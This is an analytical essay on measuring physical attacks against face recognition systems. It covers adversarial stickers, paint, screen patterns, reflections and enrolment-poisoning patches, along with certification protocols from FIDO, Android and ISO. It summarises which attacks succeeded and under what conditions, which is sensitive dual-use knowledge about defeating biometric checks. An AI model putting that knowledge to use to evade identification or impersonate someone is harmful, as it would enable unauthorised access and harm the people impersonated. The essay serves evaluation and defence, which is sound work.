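*Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives one of the clearest measurements of the total loss, using FaceAdv, a method for optimising stickers. The researchers recruited ten student volunteers and tested three models, ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet. Each model fed a classifier that chose among 153 people, including the volunteers. The researchers had full access to the systems and filmed everyone with the same webcam. They kept the stickers small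 partly to evade liveness detection, but they did not run PAD to check this.

| Model | Obfuscation, image files | Obfuscation, real stickers | Impersonation, image files | Impersonation, real stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 84.00% | 75.00% | 63.17% | 4.17% |
| CosFace | 100% | 100% | 88.67% | 29.17% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 100% | 94.50% | 54.17% |

The success rate of obfuscation fell little. The average success rate of impersonation fell by 53 percentage points, from 82% to 29%, so only about a third of it remained. Against ArcFace, about one fifteenth remained. Shen and colleagues describe the average fall in impersonation as 50%, which could suggest that half of the success remained.

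The 3,300 physical impersonation tests reported for each system come from ten attackers with three targets each. The attackers were filmed for 20 seconds at a time, and about 110 frames were taken from each video. All the frames of one video show the same person wearing the same stickers in the same light, so the 3,300 tests represent at most 30 separate cases.

There may have been fewer than ten attackers, judging by the published percentages. Nearly every physical impersonation rate in the paper is a multiple of 1/24 (4.17% is 1/24, 29.17% is 7/24 and 54.17% is 13/24), and nearly every physical obfuscation rate is a multiple of 1/8. Eight attackers with three targets each would produce these rates if the researchers scored each pair once, as a success or a failure. Ten attackers scored frame by frame would be unlikely to produce them. If this is right, the result for ArcFace is one success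 in 24.

Small changes in lighting and head pose changed the rates substantially. With FaceNet, the impersonation rate fell from 54% to 29% in dim light, and to 17% when the volunteers turned their heads one way or looked up. With ArcFace, it rose from 4% to 29% when they turned the other way, which brought the side of the face with most of the stickers into full view. ArcFace would have looked almost immune if only frontal poses had been tested. But there were so few independent cases that some of these differences may be due to chance.

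Shen and colleagues also tried a later spectacle method from Sharif's group. It achieved impersonation in 15% to 71% of cases in image files, depending on the model, but the real spectacles achieved none against any of the three models. Obfuscation with the same method still succeeded in 50% to 62.5% of physical tests. These results come from a rival team's reproduction, although the team first checked that it worked against the older kind of model used in the original research. The 2016 impersonation rates are therefore a poor guide to how printed spectacles perform against later models.

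### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In most physical tests in this field, researchers photograph the wearer and run the pictures through open-source models or an online service rather than testing a complete product. Wang and colleagues cite only four of the 40 papers in their survey as testing whole systems, such as phones.

Three more recent tests aimed at obfuscation. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* moved its grey forehead patch from digital images to real people. *Adversarial Camouflage* used painted stripes and chevrons. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed a pattern on a smartphone held in front of part of the face, an attack they call DiPA. A fourth test, the Ghost Attack by Fitzsimmons and Czajka, used a reflection in glass and aimed mainly at impersonation.

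| Test | People | Cameras | Recognition systems | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack* | 10 | Not named | 2 models | None |
| *Adversarial Camouflage* | 20 | Not named | 10 models | None |
| Leonenkova and colleagues | 5 | 1 | 1 commercial camera system | Not reported |
| Fitzsimmons and Czajka | No live people; pictures of 100 | 1 phone | 5 models | 3 models, scored separately |

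The researchers optimised a single forehead patch for all wearers using only ArcFace's scores. Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera, for 60 seconds indoors and 60 seconds outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which was not used in the optimisation, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

The pattern worked better on FaceNet than on the model it was made for, which is unusual. This must be partly because FaceNet is easier to disturb, as the borrowed foreheads showed. There is also no figure for the same people walking past with bare foreheads, so nobody can tell how many of the errors the patch caused.

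The scoring rule also matters, because a stranger in the gallery only has to outscore the wearer, which becomes more likely as the gallery grows. The researchers used two public photo collections as galleries, LFW and CelebA, and CelebA has nearly twice as many people. All four rates (two models, indoors and outdoors) were higher with CelebA. When discussing the paper's limitations, the researchers describe the physical test as small and indoor, although their results include the outdoor recordings.

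*Adversarial Camouflage*, which tests face paint, has better controls. The researchers photographed 20 people with no paint, with a random pattern and with two optimised patterns, in five poses and at two distances. The 1,120 photographs include some with glasses, for people who normally wear them. The researchers set each model's threshold on the unpainted photographs from the same sessions.

Without paint, the ten models were right in 99.5% of comparisons on average. The random pattern lowered this to 94.9%, and the more effective of the optimised patterns lowered it to 80.2%. Random paint alone produced about five points of that 19-point fall, so most of it is due to the optimisation. The effect varied widely between models. The two versions of FaceNet fell to 55% and 49%, while four of the other models stayed above 94%.

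The same pattern was far more effective in simulation. When the researchers used an image generator to paint it onto existing photographs, average accuracy fell to 26%, 54 points lower than with real paint. The step from simulated to real paint can't explain the whole gap, because the two figures come from different people and different photographs, and the real sessions had even light and high image quality, which make recognition easier. The real paint did lower the similarity scores towards the threshold, but often not past it, which may be another reason for the gap.

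Several participants reported that their phones failed to unlock while they wore an optimised pattern. The researchers suspect that phones use stricter thresholds than the ones in their test. That is plausible, but either the comparison or PAD could have caused the failures, and there is no count of failures with the random pattern.

DiPA displays its pattern on a phone screen. It is the only one of these attacks tested on a commercial camera with its own recognition software. The researchers had no access to that software, so they optimised the patterns against three open models together. For each method, five volunteers each tried five personal patterns five times, for a total of 125 trials per method.

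DiPA prevented correct identification in 48% of trials (roughly 60), and a version with smoother patterns did so in 56% (roughly 70). Three older methods, shown on the same kind of screen, did so in 24% to 28% (roughly 30 to 35). The difference would be clear if the trials were independent, but they were not quite independent because there were only five people and each pattern appeared five times.

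Leonenkova and colleagues say an advantage of screens is that patterns no longer need smoothing, but the smoothed patterns did better than the unsmoothed ones on camera. The difference was only about ten trials, so it is weak evidence about which version works better.

A phone in front of the face also hides part of it, but the researchers say that recognition still worked when the phone showed a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern. They give no counts for these controls. The camera still detected a face, so DiPA did more than prevent face detection. The researchers did not test proprietary defences and do not report whether the camera had PAD switched on. It is unknown whether active PAD would have raised an alarm in response to the phone, which would decide the outcome at a staffed watchlist.

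Ghost Attack belongs with the replicas because it uses a reflection in glass to add a picture of the target's face to the scene, and does not optimise a pattern against a model. Its test is the broadest of the four, covering recognition, PAD and morph detection. Morph detectors look for pictures that blend two people, which are a danger mainly at enrolment.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka set the recognition models to a false match rate of 1% and found that between 0% and 7.3% of frames, depending on the model, matched the person in the reflection. Some frames appear to have had a faint reflection or none, so a steady, strong reflection might have matched more often. The higher acceptance rates that the paper emphasises include the third-person matches discussed earlier.

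The PAD tests always showed the camera a photograph on a laptop screen instead of a live person, because this made them easier to repeat. By the standard's definition, showing a camera a face on a screen is already a presentation attack, so PAD should have rejected these pictures even with no reflection. Instead, the three PAD models accepted between 90% and 95% of them as genuine. With a strong reflection, the models accepted 80%, 88% and 96% of frames, so two of the three accepted somewhat fewer frames than they had without it.

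So the test shows that these PAD models were poor at detecting a laptop screen, but it gives little evidence of how they would classify a live person behind a reflection. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that living subjects would not have changed their conclusions, because the models rarely rejected the screen pictures when the attack was absent. They are treating a failure of PAD as evidence that the screen was a fair substitute for a face.

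At a threshold that would flag 3% of genuine pictures, the four morph detectors each missed between 16% and 61% of the attack frames. On blended pictures made with ordinary software, two missed none, one missed 40% and one missed all. The researchers trained all four themselves because they could not obtain existing models, so the results may depend as much on the training as on the reflection.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe the attack as defeating the three components simultaneously, but scored each one separately. Access requires the same frame to pass PAD and match the target. If a share *a* of frames matches and a share *b* passes PAD, the share that does both is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*.

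If the PAD rates held for the same frames, between 3.5% and 7.3% of frames would pass both the recognition model with the highest rate (7.3%) and the most lenient PAD model. With the strictest PAD model, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 7.3%, depending on whether the frames that looked most like the target also looked most like an attack. A tester would have to log both decisions for every frame to find the actual share.

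## Enrolling the target identity

Every score in the log is measured against the enrolled reference, so how the tester enrols the target identity affects all later results. Even a perfect mask may fail against a blurred reference, and a useless mask may seem to work if the attacker happens to look like the target.

### What enrolment fixes

The tester first chooses whose face to enrol. Developers can tune a system to faces they already have, so it is better to enrol someone whose face they don't have. For Common Criteria evaluations, *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), the Czech edition of the attack-testing standard, calls it essential that the developer does not know the test crew beforehand.

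The quality of the reference depends partly on its source. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for online login, sets certification rules in its *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025). For remote identity checks, the reference can be either a photograph of an identity document or the digital picture that a phone reads from the document's chip. Laboratories must test the two separately because their quality differs. At the higher certification level, the rate at which the system rejects genuine users must stay below 7% for photographed documents and below 5% for chips.

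Some systems can hardly use documents. In an earlier test by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), 14 of 16 systems had failure rates below 1% when processing selfies, but only six did when processing documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*. If a system has no usable reference, its rejection of a mask doesn't show that it can resist impersonation.

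The number of reference images is harder to control. The FIDO Alliance lets a product build one reference from several samples and says that the tester should not see this happening. The tester can still record what the product asked the volunteer to do, such as turning her head. If the system stores *m* separate references and uses the best score, then:

*s*(*x*) = max[*s*(*x*, *r*₁), …, *s*(*x*, *r*ₘ)].

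An extra reference can raise this score but never lower it, so it can only make impersonation easier and obfuscation harder. For people who enrol several fingers, the FIDO Alliance uses the same formula as for a gallery search, with fingers in place of people. Five fingers, each with a false match rate of 1 in 50,000, give a combined rate of about 1 in 10,000, the highest the Alliance allows. Several pictures of one face should raise the rate by less, because a stranger who fails against one picture will probably fail against the others.

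In identification, the result also depends on who else is in the gallery. ISO/IEC 30107-3 notes that a concealer's chance of matching nobody depends on the number of stored references and the thresholds, and it requires reports to state whether the test subjects were in the searched database. An impersonator who is also enrolled is a problem at a door without badges, because the door may open for her under her own name. The tester should leave her out of the gallery or count only matches to the target.

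The vendor sets the threshold, but the FIDO Alliance's rules require it to stay fixed during testing. Tests with honest users and tests with attack instruments must both use the threshold that corresponds to the vendor's claimed false accept rate. Otherwise a vendor could choose a lenient threshold for honest users and a strict one for attack instruments.

### Baseline checks

Before using an attack instrument, the tester needs results without it.

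| Aim | Who presents a bare face | Compared with | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Target | Target's reference | Reliable match |
| Impersonation | Attacker | Target's reference | No match |
| Obfuscation | Attacker | Attacker's own reference | Reliable match |

These presentations should use the same lighting and distance as the attacks, with PAD switched on if it will be on during the attacks. A system that classifies the target's real face as an attack will also refuse a mask of her, so that refusal would be little evidence that the system can tell the two apart.

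Suppose a laboratory tests a mask of an employee 20 times, the door opens 14 times, and the laboratory reports a success rate of 70%. The wearer then tries without the mask, and the door opens 13 times in 20. The system already often matches the wearer's bare face to the employee, so the test gives almost no evidence that the mask helped.

It is just as easy to overestimate a system's resistance. If the door opens for the mask once in 20 tries, that is little evidence of resistance when it opens for the employee herself only twice in 20.

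For obfuscation, suppose a barred gambler wears patterned spectacles in front of a casino's watchlist camera, and the system misses him in 18 of 20 presentations. The casino's photograph of him is 15 years old, and the system misses him in 15 of 20 presentations even without the spectacles. The spectacles therefore lowered his match rate only from 25% to 10%, and most of their apparent 90% success would have happened without them. If the casino had forgotten to enrol him, the system would have missed him every time, with or without spectacles.

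A match can be reliable without succeeding every time. The Biometrics iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026), a draft set of Common Criteria requirements for unlocking devices, allows a false non-match rate of up to 5%. To test searches, NIST builds a gallery, searches it with other pictures of the people in it, and counts how often the right person fails to appear at or above the threshold. Repeating this procedure with the bare-faced attacker gives the baseline for obfuscation.

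A vendor's false match rate cannot replace checking whether the unaided attacker matches the target. The rate is an average over many pairs of people, so even if it is 1 in 10,000, the laboratory could happen to choose a pair who match nearly every time.

### Random, similar and look-alike pairs

Testers can pair attackers and targets at random, match them by age, sex and ethnicity, or choose pairs who look alike. Random pairs suit tests of an attacker who cannot choose whom to impersonate, while lookalikes are more realistic for a thief who has several stolen identity cards and will use the one that looks most like him.

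NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019) compared 883,356 immigration portraits with one another, making about 195 billion comparisons for each algorithm. It grouped the false matches in eight ways, from random pairs to pairs of people of the same country, sex and age. Each algorithm's threshold stayed the same throughout, so the differences came from how the portraits were paired.

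The selfie-matching track of DHS's 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally tested 16 commercial systems with 1,632 volunteers, three phone models and genuine US state identity documents. For the median system, the false match rate was about 11 times higher for pairs of people of similar age, sex and race than for random pairs. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that only seven systems had an acceptable rate for similar pairs. Only three met the stricter goal of less than 0.01%, according to *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, a press release from Paravision, one of the three. Another vendor, Shufti, had a rate below 0.01% overall but reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people, or 0.02%.

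These figures are false match rates for plain faces, although the headline refers to "spoof attacks". They show how often the unaided attacker would get in, which is the second row of the table above.

If a system falsely matches 0.01% of random pairs and 0.11% of similar ones, the risk for a single similar pair is about 1 in 900, far below the success rates of good attack instruments. But an attacker who can pick from 1,000 similar people has about a 67% chance of finding at least one whom the system already confuses with him, if the comparisons are independent. A tester who searches for the best look-alike therefore has to check with particular care whether the bare faces already match.

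At the Rally, three vendors' systems rejected genuine users in more than half of comparisons, Biometric Update reports. Such a system would probably do very well in a mask test because it often rejects even the target's real face, so the result would be misleading without the target's own baseline.

Vendors' thresholds may not produce the promised rates either. In the earlier DHS test, the vendors aimed for one false match in 10,000. With random pairs, five of 14 systems came within a factor of three of that rate. With similar pairs, only two did, and ten of the other 12 were too permissive. According to Biometric Update, Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the test facility, said similarity usually raises the false match rate about tenfold, which suggests setting a target ten times stricter when demographic data is lacking.

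Demographic similarity does not make two people look-alikes. NIST (2019) points out that people of the same sex, age group and national origin may differ in height and hair colour, among other things. Twins are the extreme case of resemblance. In a talk, Grother, one of the researchers behind NIST's PAD test, named twins and siblings as a cause of high scores between different people in a search of 12 million mugshots. He also named a clerical cause, one person enrolled under two identities, which a tester should rule out before calling a match false.

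I would use random pairs to estimate how well an instrument works in general, and similar pairs to estimate what a selective attacker could achieve. A report should present the two separately and give the result for each pair. The tester also has to choose the pairs before the attacks, because replacing pairs that fail would invalidate both estimates.

### References that change during the test

Some systems update the reference after a successful match, to keep up with changes such as a new beard or ageing. This is called template adaptation, and it means an accepted attack can make the next one easier. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019) has a separate clause on template adaptation.

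Suppose the system mixes a share *α* of each accepted sample *x* into the reference *r*:

*r*(new) = (1 − *α*)*r* + *αx*, rescaled to length one.

Let *α* be 0.2 and the threshold 0.40, and let all the vectors start with length one. A mask scores 0.50 against the original reference and is accepted. Against the new reference, the same mask scores 0.65. A second, poorer mask has a similarity of 0.80 to the first and would have scored 0.35 against the original reference. Against the new one it scores 0.48, so it is accepted too. It would have been rejected if the tester had presented it first, so the number of accepted masks depends on the order of presentation.

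In an obfuscation test, if the system recognises a volunteer in patterned spectacles and updates her reference from that picture, the spectacles will probably hide her less well next time. Even the baseline presentations can change the reference.

The simplest remedy is to switch updating off. If that is impossible, the tester should restore a saved copy of the original reference after every accepted presentation, or enrol the person again if the system cannot restore one. The FIDO Alliance requires vendors to supply test equipment that can clear an enrolment. Because re-enrolment uses new pictures, it produces a slightly different reference, and the tester has to repeat the baseline checks. The tester also has to re-enrol the person when a new software version affects references.

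A tester who doesn't know whether a product updates its references may be able to find out with the same equipment. It has to export references, store all the data behind each decision, and repeat comparisons offline. Running one stored presentation against the reference from before a series of attacks and the reference from after it will show whether the decision has changed. (An unchanged decision does not prove that the reference is unchanged, since the score may have moved without crossing the threshold.)

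Resetting the reference lets the laboratory compare instruments on equal terms, but in a real attack the reference would not be reset between attempts. If the product will update references in service, the laboratory should also run some series with updating on. It should report each of these series as a sequence rather than as separate trials, because one presentation can change the reference used for the next.

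### Attacking enrolment itself

The attacks described so far assume that the target enrolled honestly, but an attacker can also corrupt the reference during enrollment. ISO/IEC 30107-3 lists several ways to do this, including enrolling another person's face, a synthetic face, or "universal" characteristics that many people share.

*UniID* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated a version of the last of these. An employee wears a printed patch while enrolling, which moves the stored reference towards the faces of chosen accomplices. Afterwards, the employee and the accomplices all pass as the employee with bare faces, so PAD at the door has no mask or pattern to detect. A test with an honestly enrolled target would not reveal the weakness.

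One of their illustrations includes a proper baseline, in which two accomplices scored 0.20 and 0.18 against the employee's ordinary picture, below the threshold of 0.24. Against the picture with the patch, they scored 0.43 and 0.31, while the employee's own score fell only from 0.66 to 0.57.

Success depended heavily on the choice of accomplices. In a first trial on image files, with one employee and ten randomly chosen accomplices, the patch worked for nine of the ten individuals, ten of the 45 pairs, four of the 120 trios and none of the 848 larger groups. Wu and colleagues then selected accomplices whose faces were close to the employee's and to one another's, as measured by the recognition models. Success on the same model and photo collection rose to 100% for pairs and 93% for trios. They had also moved the patch from the cheek to the eyebrow and changed the optimisation, so the improvement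 can't all be attributed to selection. The move probably explains little, since cheek patches with selected accomplices still worked on a similar model for at least 99% of pairs and about 80% of trios.

Selection also makes it harder to tell how much the patch contributes. With one accomplice, the rule picks the person in the pool who already most resembles the employee. If a threshold accepts one random stranger in 10,000, the closest of 10,000 strangers would match without a patch about 63% of the time. The published success rates do not subtract such matches. The nine successes in ten with random accomplices are better evidence that the patch has an effect, although they all involve a single employee.

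In tests with 20 volunteers and real patches, the attack succeeded against two commercial systems, Face++ and ArcSoft, in 86% to 87% of cases with one accomplice, 41% to 47% with two, and at most 2% with three or more. An attempt counted as a success only if every accomplice scored above the threshold, which partly explains the steep fall. These success rates don't account for PAD or a human check at enrolment, either of which might have stopped an employee with a large printed patch across the nose and eyebrows.

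Enrolment may be unsupervised. In the researchers' survey of 52 users of face authentication, about 85% said nobody had supervised their enrolment. The Biometrics iTC draft requires a password or similar proof before enrolment, which an insider already has, and leaves PAD optional at enrolment.

To cover this threat, an evaluator needs a separate test that presents the instrument at enrolment and bare faces afterwards. ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires the test report to describe the quality thresholds, the number and length of the presentations, and how closely an operator watched. The evaluator should report any successes separately from those of masks worn at recognition, because the two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

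### Consent and volunteers' face data

A volunteer who lets a laboratory make a mask of her face agrees to more than one who only lets it enrol her face, because the mask may unlock her phone and will still exist after her files are deleted. Consent should therefore cover physical copies as well as images, specify who may wear them, and state what will happen to them if she withdraws. The wearer's consent is a separate matter, particularly in obfuscation tests, where the wearer is also enrolled.

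Attack instruments made with a person's cooperation can be better than those made without it, as ISO/IEC 30107-3 notes. A mask made from a scan of a volunteer may be more accurate than one an attacker could make from holiday photographs. Such a mask is useful for estimating the worst case, but readers need to know how the laboratory obtained the face data.

A vendor could use the test images to fix its product or train it for the next test. When a laboratory runs the software in its own controlled environment, the FIDO Alliance forbids vendors to keep the images or receive them in any other way. References and stored presentations need encryption. DHS took a similar approach in its earlier test and ran the vendors' software offline, according to Biometric Update.

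Nobody can rerun a disputed comparison if the laboratory destroys everything at the end, but a leak of stored images or masks would expose faces that the volunteers cannot change. A reasonable compromise is to keep the scores, decisions and settings under coded identities, and the images and masks only for a fixed period that the volunteers have agreed to.

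## Running repeated presentations before deployment

After enrolling the target identity and recording the baseline results, a laboratory should decide how long the operator may practise, what counts as one attempt, and how to handle lockouts after several refusals. It should do this before the first counted presentation, because all three would affect how often an office door opens if the operator holds a mask up to it a hundred times.

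### The order of work

The laboratory first records the hardware, software version and every setting of the item under test, and turns off automatic updates so that the item stays the same throughout. This is harder when the recognition software runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor could replace it without the laboratory noticing. For products that consist only of software, the FIDO Alliance requires the vendor to supply a self-contained copy that the laboratory alone controls during the test. Some products need more than one test. If a door uses an ordinary camera by day and a near-infrared one at night, the laboratory has to test both configurations.

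Next, the laboratory chooses its attack instruments and checks their quality. The FIDO Alliance requires this check for each artefact before use, for instance by matching it on a similar system without PAD. Under a comparable rule in Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, a phone maker's test is invalid if its instruments could not match with PAD switched off. The result therefore applies only to masks that passed. If half of the masks fail, an attacker who can't run the check will succeed at less than the published rate, so the laboratory should report how many instruments it discarded.

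The laboratory then enrols the target and runs the bare-face controls. Next, operators try different positions, lighting and instruments to find a set-up that works. They run the measured series only after this search, repeating a chosen set-up a fixed number of times.

The FIDO Alliance requires a log entry for every interaction with the product, giving the time, the tester, the type of attempt, and the expected and actual outcomes. Practice attempts, threshold changes and sensor cleaning need entries too. If a mask starts to work at 2.15 pm, for example, it is useful to know that somebody wiped the lens at 2.10. The laboratory keeps the log and shows it to the Alliance only on request.

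After each series, the laboratory restores the system to its earlier state by clearing any lockout, putting back the original reference, and checking the settings against its record. It then repeats the target's bare-face control. If the door opened for her in 19 of 20 tries before the series but only 12 of 20 after it, something has probably changed, and the laboratory should find out what before trusting the results in between.

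### Attempts and transactions

Suppose the door allows three attempts before it refuses entry, and an operator wearing a mask of the employee produces this log:

| Time | Response of the door | Transaction | Attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | "Move closer" (no usable picture) | 1 | 1 |
| 10:02:11 | "Try again" (no match) | 1 | 2 |
| 10:02:17 | "Access refused" (no match) | 1 | 3 |
| 10:03:40 | Door opens | 2 | 1 |

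An attempt is a single try, and a transaction includes every attempt until the door opens or refuses entry. Either can count as a presentation, so the mask's success rate here is either one in four attempts (25%) or one in two transactions (50%). Android counts attempts but excludes those in which the phone did not get enough data to try a match, so by its method the rate would be one in three.

The FIDO Alliance counts transactions, each of which can include several attempts. The vendor decides how many attempts to allow, and the operator keeps presenting the instrument until it matches or the transaction ends. A transaction should take no more than 30 seconds. Allowing more attempts makes the test harder to pass. If a mask has a 3% chance of matching at each attempt and the attempts are independent, it succeeds in 3% of transactions with one attempt each, but in about 14% of transactions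 with five. With a limit of 7%, the same software would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

The result can also depend on how attempts without a usable picture are counted. Suppose a mask is tested in 150 transactions of one attempt each. The door gets no usable picture in 100 of them and opens in ten. The FIDO Alliance's rules give a rate of 10 in 150, or 6.7%, which is how often the door opened in the test. The Alliance counts a failure to capture the face as an unsuccessful attack because some products respond to a detected attack this way. Android's rules leave out the failed captures, so the rate is 10 in 50, or 20%. This higher figure is a better guide to what an attacker could do after learning to give the camera a clear picture.

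### Searching and measuring

A success rate measured during the search can be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose operators try 40 combinations of angle and lighting, with ten presentations of each, and the mask's true success rate is 10% in every combination. The probability that at least one combination succeeds three or more times is 95%, and the probability that at least one succeeds four or more times is 40%. A laboratory that reported its best combination would probably claim a rate of 30% or 40% for an attack that works 10% of the time. In a new series, that combination's rate would tend to fall back to 10%, because its earlier result was luck.

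Suppose that one combination works 80% of the time and the other 39 never work. The search will produce about eight successes in 400 presentations, or 2%. This is a fair estimate of the success rate for someone who is still looking for the right angle, but it greatly understates the risk from someone who has found it.

The laboratory should therefore use the search only to choose a set-up, and then measure that set-up with new presentations. If it reuses the mask from the search, the result applies only to that mask. Testing new copies of the mask extends the result to the series, and testing masks of other enrolled people extends it to the species. The laboratory should still report the search, because the number of presentations before the first success indicates how much effort an attacker would need.

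Android's protocol separates calibration from testing. In the calibration phase, testers move each kind of instrument around the phone in steps of ten degrees, above, below and to both sides, and record where the phone unlocks. They also vary conditions such as lighting and phone orientation. In the test phase, they use the position that unlocked the phone most reliably and make at least ten attempts with each of at least ten enrolled faces. Google wants the rate to describe attacks on the system's weakest point.

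Calibration and testing aren't fully separate, because the face used for calibration can also be one of the ten in the test. If the calibrated position suits that face unusually well, the overall rate could rise by several percentage points. Testing with ten other faces would remove the problem and take little extra work.

The security company IOActive (2025) also looks for a working attack first when it tests phones. Its researchers study the recognition method, devise set-ups to get past it, and calculate Android's spoof acceptance rate once they have unlocked the phone. This is a sensible use of laboratory time, but it produces rates only for phones the researchers managed to unlock, so an average of those rates would exaggerate the weakness of phones in general.

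The FIDO Alliance prescribes no calibration phase and says that test operators should allow "natural variability" over the ten transactions with each instrument. A rate of 7% under these rules is an average over somewhat different presentations, whereas under Android's rules it comes from the most favourable position the testers could find. Other things being equal, 7% is harder for a system to achieve under Android's rules.

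### Order, operators and lockouts

If a laboratory runs all its bare-face controls in the morning and all its attacks in the afternoon, a change in daylight can look like an effect of the mask. Mixing controls and attacks avoids this. The letters that the laboratory iBeta issues after PAD tests typically describe one genuine presentation after every three attacks, up to 150 attacks and 50 genuine presentations for each species. If the system refuses the genuine user in the middle of a series, the operator also learns that it may have locked or failed.

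Mixing genuine presentations with attacks has a drawback on products that count consecutive failures, because a genuine success may reset the counter. The laboratory would then never see the lockout that a real attacker would face. If a device component updates its reference, the FIDO Alliance has the laboratory first train the reference on genuine matches and then switch updating off, so that genuine presentations during the test cannot alter it.

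Masks wear out and operators improve, so results can also drift within a series. If a mask succeeds in two of the first ten presentations and six of the last ten, the overall rate of 40% describes neither the beginner nor the practised operator. It is better to give each operator the same amount of practice beforehand and exclude those attempts from the measured count. The FIDO Alliance requires reports to describe the operators' training and experience with attacks, how many operators could not use the instruments, and how many times each instrument was presented. Reports must also give the order of presentations with and without instruments.

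Operators should not see similarity scores during the measured series. An operator who sees the score rise from 0.31 to 0.36 as she tilts her head will tilt it further, and so go back to searching for a pose that scores higher. The software can record the scores for later analysis without displaying them. Messages the product shows every user, such as "move closer", should stay on, because a real attacker would see them too. If the product would also show an attacker its scores, the laboratory can test that case separately.

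Lockouts interrupt testing when a laboratory needs 150 transactions, and the FIDO Alliance recommends turning rate limits off for the test. For remote identity checks in service, it allows at most five transactions. A buyer who reads that an attack succeeds in 7% of transactions may therefore want to know the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in five. If the transactions are independent, that chance is about 30%. But if the attack nearly always works on one face in 15 and never on the others, it stays near 7% however many times the attacker tries. The laboratory can tell these cases apart if it keeps the results for each face. It should also run a short series with the limits on to check that refused masks count towards the lockout.

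### FIDO, Android, iBeta and Common Criteria

The FIDO Alliance's current rules appear to be version 4.1, dated 6 January 2025. They sort attacks into three levels of difficulty:

- Level A attacks take less than a day, no special skill and ordinary equipment. Examples are a printed photograph, or a photograph from social media on a phone screen.
- Level B attacks take up to a week and some proficiency, and need better source material, such as a video of the target. Paper masks belong here.
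- Level C attacks take longer and need experts or special equipment. Silicone masks and 3D-printed faces belong here.

A laboratory tests six species from Level A, eight from Level B and none from Level C. It enrols 15 people and makes one instrument of each species for each person, for a total of 210. Each instrument gets ten transactions, or 150 per species and 2,100 in total. At the maximum of 30 seconds each, these would take 17.5 hours, so making the instruments is probably the larger job.

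The limits apply to the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impersonation presentations that the complete system accepts. A component for a phone or similar device must stay within 15% for every species (22 successes in 150) at the lower levels of certification, or 7% (10 in 150) at the higher ones. A remote face verification product must stay within 7% for every species and also within 4% over all species together, which the FIDO Alliance translates into at most 84 successes in 2,100. (Elsewhere in the same document the overall rate must be *less* than 4%, which would permit only 83.) A product with ten successes for every species would meet the limit for each species but fail the overall limit, with 140 successes in total.

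The FIDO Alliance has changed these limits several times. A January 2018 draft required less than 20% for most species and allowed up to 50% for the others. The Alliance introduced the 7% limit in 2020 and the choice between 15% and 7% in 2021. A certificate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the rules applied.

The fourteen species can include near-duplicates, because the FIDO Alliance counts each make and model of printer or screen as a separate species. The six Level A species could be the same photographs on three kinds of paper print and three kinds of screen. The laboratory must also give the vendor its recipes and materials "well in advance of testing", which makes tests fairer and easier to compare but lets the vendor prepare for those particular instruments. The rules partly compensate by requiring the laboratory, which has access to the product, to choose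 four of the eight Level B species to suit the product's technology.

The threshold depends on the claimed false accept rate (the share of transactions in which the system accepts a stranger who makes no effort to deceive it). The FIDO Alliance gives two different maximums for this rate at BioLevel 2, one of the two levels with the 7% attack limit. Its summary table gives 1%, but the running text gives 0.01%. The table must be right, because BioLevel 2 requires only 25 people, far too few to demonstrate a rate of 0.01%. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* also reports a benchmark of 1% for a certified fingerprint sensor.

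The same sensor had an IAPAR below 1% in 2,100 transactions. That figure pools all species, so the fewer than 21 successes could be spread evenly or come mostly from one species. Since the sensor passed, no species can have had more than ten. The FIDO Alliance requires the full report to give the rate for the most successful species, which is more useful to a buyer than the pooled rate.

The Android Developers Blog (2018) explains that Google introduced the spoof acceptance rate because the usual error rates do not account for an active attacker. Android uses the rate to sort phones' biometric systems into three classes. A phone with a Class 3 system, the strongest, can go up to 72 hours before requiring a PIN or password.

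| Class | All species | Level A | Level B | Any single species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |

The percentages are maximum spoof acceptance rates. A phone can be in the strongest class even if one species unlocks it in up to 40% of attempts, provided the others succeed rarely enough. With one species at 40% and ten species tested equally often, the other nine would have to average about 3.3%. Android strongly recommends, but does not require, keeping every species within 7%. The FIDO Alliance would fail a phone with a 40% rate for one species at any level. However, Android's tests include 3D-printed masks, which the Alliance places in Level C and does not test.

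The minimum of ten attempts on each of ten faces is also far below the 385 attempts per face that Android recommends for a margin of error of five percentage points. With ten people, the recommended number would take about 32 hours of presentations. A manufacturer's report should therefore give the number of attempts as well as the class.

Both protocols concentrate on replicas and measure only impersonation. Android's expressly excludes patterns that do not copy the user's face, though its guidance provides for revising the protocol if such attacks prove effective against systems that measure depth. All the examples of face instruments in the FIDO Alliance's rules are replicas. A laboratory that wants to test optimised spectacles, or whether a barred gambler can avoid being recognised by a camera, has to write its own protocol.

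ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to test and report but sets no pass mark. iBeta, a laboratory that tests to this standard, groups its tests into levels by the effort the attack instruments require, and applies its own pass criteria. A vendor's claim that a product conforms to the standard is therefore incomplete unless it gives the laboratory's test level and pass criteria.

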